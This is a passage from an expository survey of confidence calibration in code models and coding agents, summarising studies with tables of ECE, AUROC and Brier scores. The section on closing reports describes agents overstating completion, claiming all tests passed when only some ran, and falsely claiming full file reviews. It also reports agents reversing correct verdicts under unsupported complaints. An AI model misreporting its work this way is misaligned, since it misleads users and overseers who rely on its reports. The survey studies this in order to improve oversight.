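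Siddiq and colleagues conclude that models judge whether code is secure better than whether it works, because ECE was lower for security. But the models were also less confident about security, which could explain the lower ECE without any better judgment. Qwen's confidence averaged about 0.91 that its programs worked and 0.26 that they were secure, when 14% worked and 6% were secure. For all three models, the Brier score for security was worse than a constant guess would get.

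The wording of the question also affects the result. The prompt told the models to assume that the code passed its functional tests, but the grading counted code that failed those tests as insecure. About 39% of GPT-4o mini's working programs were secure. If the model had answered 0.39 every time, it would have been calibrated on the question asked but would have appeared overconfident by 0.25 under the grading. Scoring only the programs that pass the functional tests removes this mismatch. This reduced ECE by 31% to 39% but discarded 46% to 86% of the programs.

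In the main results, 34% of all the programs GPT-4o mini generated both were insecure and had a confidence of at least 0.8. The paper's discussion gives this as the failure rate among high-confidence programs, but that rate was at least 70%, since only 14% of all programs were secure.

One method in the study reached an ECE of almost 0. Its confidence was the share of 20 sampled programs that passed the security checks. The same checks produced the verdicts used to score that confidence, so the low error was a result of the method's design. The method also can't be used on code that nobody has checked.

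### Marking doubtful lines

A programmer reviewing a long function needs to know which line to check. Token probabilities are an imperfect guide to this. Spiess and colleagues found that they were well calibrated for predicting the next token in existing code, but that measures how well they predict what a programmer wrote, not whether the code works. A harmless variable name may have a low probability because it is unusual, and a faulty line can have a high probability because it resembles ordinary code.

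Calibration is harder to test for line confidences than for whole-program confidences, because a failed test doesn't identify the faulty line. An analyst can compare the program with a repaired version and count the changed lines as wrong, but the labels then depend on the repair. One programmer might change `rain[1:]` to `rain`, while another leaves that line alone and adds the missing reading elsewhere. An analyst with repairs from several programmers could label each line with the share who changed it, much like the vote shares for contested claims.

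According to Spiess and colleagues, an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues found that colored highlights were useful when they marked the tokens that programmers were likely to edit, but less useful when they were based on the model's own token probabilities. The edit-based highlights came from human data, so they indicate what an accurate tool could achieve. A practical tool would have to predict the edits, which Johnson and colleagues have tried to do by comparing several completions of the same file.

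An analyst could test whether highlights are calibrated as well as useful by asking programmers how likely each highlighted line is to need a change, then comparing their answers with the changes the finished program required.

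## Confidence in the finished work of coding agents

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to find out why a program's monthly rainfall totals are wrong and fix them. The agent reads the code, edits several files, runs commands and hands over a patch (a set of changes to the program) with a short report. The user can't tell from confidence in a single function whether the whole job succeeded.

### The probability of success, and when to ask for it

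Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, define the quantity as the probability that an agent built on a given model succeeds at a task, given the information $I$ available at the time:

$$c = \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{task}, I).$$

Before the agent starts work, $I$ contains the request and the existing code. During the work it also contains the steps so far, and afterward it contains the finished patch. An early estimate can help the user decide whether to give the agent the task, and a late one can help them decide whether to accept the patch. Success usually means passing tests that the agent never saw.

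The estimate for one task can change as information comes in, but over many tasks, calibrated estimates must average to the success rate at every stage. If an agent solves 35 of 100 tasks, its estimates should average 35% before, during and after the work.

### Three models on 100 tasks

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that require changing an average of 107 lines across about four files. Three models attempted the tasks, and an assessor built on each model estimated that model's chance of success. The assessor could read the code but not run it. In one variation, it was prompted to look for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate.

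| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a bug search | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a bug search | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Brier score after a bug search | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
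| Brier score of a constant guess | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Every average confidence estimate is far too high. The bug search gave the best Brier scores in the study, and even those are worse than the scores from always predicting each model's success rate.

For all three models, estimates made beforehand separated success from failure slightly better than ordinary estimates made afterward, although the assessor had less information. The evidence is weak, since the 95% interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and Claude's intervals are about as wide. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch makes the assessor more confident. On a task about dark mode in a web browser, the assessor first put the chance of success at 45% because the agent would need to know an exact setting name. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing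 a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

Looking for bugs can counteract this. An ordinary review gave a one-line fix for a library catalog an 85% chance of working, while the bug search found that another function would still drop the new field and gave it 25%. That patch failed too. But for GPT, the bug search lowered estimates by almost the same amount on working patches (0.11) as on failed ones (0.12), so it made the assessor more pessimistic but no better at telling them apart. Estimates fell more on failed patches than on working ones for Claude (0.16 and 0.08) and Gemini (0.18 and 0.05), but neither difference was statistically significant.

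Estimates made during the work tended to fall as it went on. Claude's averaged 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three-quarters. The true success rate was 27%, so the average must have matched it at some point in the third quarter and would have looked perfectly calibrated then. The fall in confidence didn't identify failures, since it was slightly larger on tasks Claude went on to solve (46 percentage points) than on those it failed (38 points).

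Agreement between models was no more reliable as a guide. Before the work began, all three assessors made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### An ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.58

Kaddour and colleagues also applied Platt scaling, the two-setting curve from the last section, to the ordinary estimates GPT made after the work. This cut the estimates' ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, far below the 0.30 achieved with the bug search. The 0.01 probably comes from fitting and scoring the curve on the same tasks, since even a perfectly calibrated constant guess would have an expected ECE of about 0.04 on 100 new tasks.

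The larger problem is that rescaling doesn't change the order of the estimates, so the AUROC is still 0.58. If the scores for working and failed patches follow bell curves of equal width, and 35% of all patches work, then about 40% of the patches in the half with higher estimates would work, compared with about 30% in the other half. With an AUROC of 0.80, those figures would be 55% and 15%. So although the rescaled estimates are calibrated, nearly all of them must be close to 35%, which brings back the constant-confidence problem.

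### Predicting success before an attempt

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. Newer and larger models did not generally do better, except in the Claude family.

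In a second experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row and saw the results of the jobs it accepted. It earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure, so it should have accepted any job with a probability of success above 0.5. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high.

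Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline about half the jobs, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behavior and made almost nothing. Sonnet's AUROC didn't improve with experience, and declining jobs at random would have earned it nothing. Its profit must therefore have come from an existing ability to rank tasks, which it could use only once it became more selective.

Barkan and colleagues also asked ten models for an estimate after every step on SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of software problems. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, the opposite of what Kaddour and colleagues found. The prompts may explain some of the difference, because Kaddour and colleagues told the assessor to look for signs of confusion. The final estimate was significantly better than the first at separating success from failure for only four of the ten models.

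### Models from 2026

Later studies find smaller gaps between predicted and actual success for some models, but the estimates still carry little information. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked three models to estimate their chances of success on two sets of command-line tasks before attempting them. GLM-5.2 was 13 to 15 percentage points too optimistic, while two models with about 9 billion parameters were 22 to 41 points too optimistic. Each model then tried every task 32 times to measure its success rate on each. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

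Training can improve early estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained agents on the outcomes of their attempts, which raised AUROC at the first step from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. But the estimates were no better than chance at distinguishing between attempts at the same task. The agents had learned which tasks were hard, so their early estimates could help a user decide what to delegate but not which of two attempts to keep.

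For finished work, King and colleagues tested their method of splitting "the agent completed its task" into smaller claims and multiplying the confidences. They used 900 attempts at harder problems from SWE-bench Verified by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3, which succeeded 73% of the time. These are the results with Qwen-3.8 27B as the assessor:

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
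| One direct rating | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Token probabilities of the agent's last action | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Separate claims, multiplied | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Constant guess at the success rate | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The direct rating was the worst calibrated but the best at ranking. Multiplying claim confidences halved the ECE, but the Brier score only matched that of a constant guess. On two other benchmarks, where agents succeeded less often, the method reduced overconfidence much more.

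In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to predict what share of hidden tests their rewritten programs would pass. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated it by an average of 20 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes predicted a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50. Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points. That may not reflect better self-knowledge, because the older models often predicted about 80% whatever their score, and a model with the same habit would underestimate itself if its programs passed 97% of the tests, as Opus 5's did. On one very large program, Opus 5 and Sol both predicted about 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%. The main experiments in *AgentTime* included the newer GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but tested them only on how well they judged time.

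Records of earlier work may be a better source of confidence than the agent's assessment of its own patch. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimates confidence from a bank of past experience and reports AUROCs of 0.775 to 0.846 for four models on SWE-bench Verified.

Agents that answer research questions seem to judge their finished work better than coding agents do. A research agent can check its answer against every clue in the question, whereas hidden software tests may cover cases that a coding agent never considered. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), research agents' final stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the task, no signal exceeded 0.60, because the agents often switched to a different line of search.

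### Checking the closing report claim by claim

The agent's closing report is a long-form answer about its own work, so an analyst can split it into claims and grade each one, as with the claims in a biography. Most of the evidence for checking them is in the agent's records rather than on the web. Suppose the agent in the rainfall example writes: "I fixed the monthly totals and updated every script that uses them. All tests pass."

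| Claim | Where to check | Invented finding |
|---|---|---|
| The agent updated every script that uses the totals | The changed files and a search of the code | False: it changed three of four |
| All tests pass | The test log | Overstated: it ran 40 of 60 tests |
| The monthly totals are now right | A new run on readings with known totals | Unknown until someone runs it |

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions against the records. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or did not fully establish it. They found at least one such claim in 37% of the reports.

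In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, while 13% misreported an observation such as a test result. In one case the agent correctly reported that 225 tests had passed and then wrote "Done", but it had sent the changes to the wrong branch, which the test log would not have shown.

Yang and colleagues also built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that extracts each claim and compares it with the records. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Given just a one-sentence request, the same model found only 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The published rates imply that about 20% of all claims were unfaithful. With nearly six claims per report, about 73% of reports would have contained an unfaithful claim if errors were independent, but only 37%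 did. Unfaithful claims therefore tend to cluster in the same reports, so finding one is a good reason to check the rest of the report.

A report can also match the records and still mislead. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, had coding agents build other agents to order. In 6 of 42 final reports on newly built agents, and 3 of 19 on improved ones, the builder claimed a completion that its own records contradicted. No report that admitted partial failure was contradicted. The work was worse than these rates might suggest. Eleven builds scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples the builder could see but averaged 9.9 on new cases, so a builder could truthfully report its high score and still badly mislead the user.

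Other reports mislead by leaving something out, which a claim-by-claim check can't catch. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files that contained planted defects. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 53% of those incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed full coverage, in 27% it didn't mention the gap, and in 20% it admitted the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

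Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, so these rates don't apply to all agent work. But they show why a reviewer should start from a list of what the user asked for and check the report for each item, as in a test of factual recall.

None of these studies measured whether agents' claims are calibrated, because the claims came without confidences. An analyst could ask the agent for a probability with each claim, grade the claims against the records, and compute the usual calibration scores with the claims grouped by report.

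### What a reviewer can do with an estimate

With calibrated estimates, a reviewer can set a threshold for checking patches by weighing the effort of a review against the harm of accepting a broken patch, as with the claims in an answer. If a review takes half an hour and catches every failure, and accepting a broken patch wastes five hours, the reviewer should check any patch with more than a 10% chance of failure. With uncalibrated estimates, this rule could lead the reviewer to accept many broken patches. When Gemini 3 Pro estimated a near-100% chance of success in Kaddour and colleagues' tests, only about 20% of the patches worked.

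Uncalibrated estimates can still show a reviewer which patches to check first if they rank the patches well. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) describes a small trained model whose score had an AUROC of 0.77 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.57 for the agent's stated confidence. Blocking the most doubtful patches reduced the error rate from 21% to 15%. The researchers call this a failure-likelihood score because it isn't a calibrated probability.

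GPT's rescaled estimates, nearly all close to 35%, would send every patch to review at the costs above.

Rescaling also requires graded patches from the agent currently in use. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), several models judged patches from 35 agents on 250 software problems. On the same problem, the judges wrongly accepted failed patches more often when they came from more capable agents. A correction fitted to a less capable agent could therefore leave a reviewer overconfident about its more capable replacement.

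Asking a coding agent "are you sure?" is a poor substitute for a test. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), a complaint with no failing example lowered agents' confidence by about the same amount whether or not the code met the requirement. The agents reversed their verdict on 12% of the requirements that the code met. A reviewer who suspects a fault should supply an input that triggers it.

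Little is known about how well people judge the finished work of coding agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that nearly all its evidence on human oversight predates agents that work over many steps. Researchers could begin to fill this gap by asking programmers how likely a patch is to work, first after reading only the agent's report and again after seeing its records. They could then compare both forecasts with the results of hidden tests.
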